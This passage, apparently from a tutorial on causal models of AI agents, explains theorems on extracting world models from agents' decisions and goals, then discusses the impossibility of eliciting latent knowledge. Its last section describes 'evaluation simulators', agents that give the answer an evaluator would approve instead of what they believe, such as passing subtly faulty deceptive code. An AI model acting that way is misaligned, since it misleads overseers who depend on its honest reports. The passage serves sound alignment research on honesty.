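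We still don't know how common each result would be after the change, but the second result would occur in 20% to 80% of all patients. The value of treatment 0 is therefore between 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.38 and 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62, and the value of treatment 1 is exactly 1. The gap is at least 0.38, so we can now rule out treatment 0. This conclusion requires the agent's model to satisfy the same restriction. If we know that part of the diagram but the agent doesn't, the wider bounds still apply.

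Under all of these assumptions, we still need to have seen the agent take every decision in every situation at least occasionally, as it might while exploring. The bounds are calculated as if the training probabilities were known exactly, with no allowance for small samples, and they may be unreliable where there is feedback over time. They also don't use anything the agent tells us about its plans.

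### Agents that must have an accurate causal model

An agent with the wrong medical model does perfectly well in training but would do badly after the change. If the first model in the table is true, an agent that uses the second will give treatment 0, which works for 20% of patients instead of 80%. An agent that succeeds after such changes can't be using a model that is wrong in this way.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this claim. It defines an agent as something that supplies a policy for each change in the environment. These changes are local interventions, which alter a variable's value by a rule that ignores all other variables, such as setting it to a constant, adding 2, or swapping 0 and 1. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with known probabilities. If we know the optimal policy for every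 mixture, we can recover the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility.

The method looks for the mixture at which the best decision changes. We can try this on the medical AI. Suppose we tell it that a proportion $p$ of its patients will take the second drug, without saying which ones, and increase $p$ until it switches treatments. In the original population, treatment 1 is better by 0.2. If $g$ is the AI's preference gap when everybody takes the drug, its overall gap is

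$$(1 - p) \times 0.2 + p\,g$$

This is zero at the switching point. An AI with the second model switches when $p$ is one third, which gives $g = -0.4$, the figure in the table. An AI with the first model never switches, so we would have to mix the drug with some other change that makes treatment 0 better. We can work out the size of the gap from the point at which the decision changes, but not from any single decision.

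The theorem requires that we know the agent's utility function and that the best policy depends on how the environment behaves. It holds for almost all models, but can fail in a few finely balanced ones where a variable affects the utility without changing its average, for example by changing only how much the utility varies. The agent's decision must also not affect the utility through any other variable. This condition allows tasks like classification but excludes the recommender whose posts shift opinions, and every other case with an instrumental control incentive on something in the environment. Friedl and colleagues cite work by Ceriscioli and Mohan that partially extends the theorem to such cases.

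A nearly optimal agent must have a nearly accurate causal model. If an agent's expected utility is always within $\delta$ of the best possible, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small, though we may miss arrows that represent weak effects. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out the optimal policy for any soft intervention and any utility that depends on the variables in the model.

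### Recovering a model from an agent's choice of goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) obtains a related result by varying the agent's goals instead of the environment. The environment has fixed rules and finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent sees its full state. The agent can pursue goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, and its chance of success is always at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible.

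Suppose we want to know how likely the agent thinks action $a$ in state $s$ is to lead to state $s'$. We offer it a choice between two goals that begin with different first actions. Both require it to try $a$ in state $s$ twenty times, but the first is achieved if at most $k$ of those attempts lead to $s'$, and the second if more than $k$ do. The agent's first action shows which result it thinks is more likely. If the true probability is 0.35, the chance of at most 6 such outcomes is about 0.42 and the chance of at most 7 is about 0.60. An optimal agent therefore changes its first action when $k$ goes from 6 to 7, and we can estimate that the probability is roughly 6/20 to 7/20.

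If $P$ is the true probability and $\hat{P}$ the one recovered, Richens and colleagues proved that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1 - P)}{(n - 1)(1 - \delta)}}$$

With $P = 0.35$, goals of up to 101 steps and a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. However, the bound is weak for rare events. For a probability of 0.001, the same agent's error could be nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability. A generally competent agent can therefore still know little about a route it rarely encounters. In experiments, the average error fell as agents learned to handle longer goals, and the method recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the theorem's assumptions.

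The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing how large any probability is.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state. For random policies, the failure rate has to be below one half. Otherwise the agent could toss a coin to choose between the two goals every time, and we could learn nothing from its first action. Below that threshold, the error still shrinks towards zero as the goals get longer, though the bound is looser.

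The extension to hidden states applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. After its first action, wandering at random is an optimal way to pursue either goal, so the agent only needs to know which goal is more likely to succeed. If the goals referred instead to what the agent can see, this agent could be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open how much we could recover in general from such goals, and notes that rewarding speed might also break the result.

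Cifuentes also showed that a much smaller set of goals is enough for agents that don't randomise. Each goal can be met in two ways. Either $r$ attempts in a row must all lead to $s'$, which has probability $P^r$, or $m$ attempts in a row must all lead elsewhere, which has probability $(1 - P)^m$. By varying $r$ and $m$, we can estimate $P$ with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$, faster than in the original theorem.

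### Why both sets of results can be true

One set of results implies that we often can't predict an agent's decisions because we don't know its model, and the other that competent agents must have accurate models which we can extract. They are compatible because they assume that we have observed different things:

| | What we observe | What we can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bellot and colleagues | Decisions and outcomes in the training environment | A range for the agent's preferences after a change |
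| Richens and Everitt | The agent's policy after every mixture of local interventions | The causal graph and probabilities for everything that affects the utility |
| Richens and colleagues | First actions for many long goals in one environment | The effects of the agent's actions in each state |
| Cifuentes | The same, for agents that randomise or can't see the full state | The same effects, less precisely for agents that randomise |

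To extract a model by Richens and Everitt's method, we have to observe what the agent does after many changes, but that is the behaviour Bellot and colleagues are trying to predict. Extraction is still useful when we can simulate changes easily, because the recovered model also covers changes we didn't simulate.

The other method needs only one environment, but it recovers what the agent's own actions do under the existing rules, which grounding already assumes the agent knows. It also requires every state to be reachable, but the medical AI's training never includes a type 2 patient with a blood pressure of 1, which is the kind of case we needed to know about.

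An agent that is competent after every change must have an accurate model. If we knew that an agent was this competent, even after changes it has not yet faced, we could predict its decisions from our own knowledge of the environment without extracting its model. Good behaviour in training doesn't establish this, because the medical AI chooses treatment 1 there with either model.

### When the goal is unknown as well

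Even an agent with a perfect causal model can be unpredictable if we don't know what it is trying to achieve. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl and colleagues use influence diagrams to study this problem for question-answering systems. Developers want such a system to report what it believes, including about things they can't check.

In the diagram, a hidden variable $Y$ affects the agent's observations, and the agent gives an answer $D$. An evaluator makes its own best guess $E$ about $Y$, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if $D$ matches $E$ and 0 otherwise. No arrow leads from $Y$ directly to the reward, because the developers can't observe $Y$.

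An answer is truthful if it states the actual value of $Y$. It is honest if it states the value that the agent's own model makes most likely, given its observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$:

$$\Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \;\geq\; \Pr_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^A$ is the agent's model. A football referee who trusts a linesman who is right 99% of the time will sometimes make an honest call that is false. Friedl and colleagues proved that honest and truthful policies coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the value of $Y$ with certainty, which is a strong requirement for a hidden variable. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem, so it also requires that theorem's conditions.

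Trying to reward true answers can fail to produce an honest agent, because the reward depends on the evaluator's guess about what is true. Suppose an engineer judges whether pieces of code are correct, and one recognisable kind of code is faulty 90% of the time, but the engineer approves it 80% of the time. An agent that calls such code faulty receives an average reward of 0.2, and one that calls it correct receives 0.8. Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes like this during training, every robustly capable agent gives the answer the evaluator would give, even when the agent believes something else. They call such an agent an evaluation simulator. This theorem has the same restrictions as Richens and Everitt's.

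The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. Suppose that the engineer judges all the training examples correctly but would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive people. The goals of giving the true answer and giving the engineer's answer then lead to the same optimal policies throughout training, and to different ones only on the deceptive code. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable on the training data, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

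The proof needs only one such agent to exist, and it uses one that has a correct model of the environment and aims to match the evaluator in every situation. This agent is optimal throughout training, so an indifferent method might produce it. Unlike Richens and Everitt's argument, this one doesn't require the decision to have no side effects on the environment. But it assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, that the agent is never wrong about what it observes, and that the answer to each question is the value of one variable.

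The theorem depends on the training method being "indifferent" between two agents, which Friedl and colleagues define to mean that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem shows that success in training can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce an evaluation simulator. Real training methods do favour some policies over others that earn the same reward, as the experiments with colour and shape showed. If developers knew that their method favoured honest agents, the theorem would not apply.

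Developers could also try using information other than the agent's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback on what the agent believes. That would require a reliable way to tell the agent's belief about the code from its prediction of the engineer's verdict, even though the two always match on the training examples.
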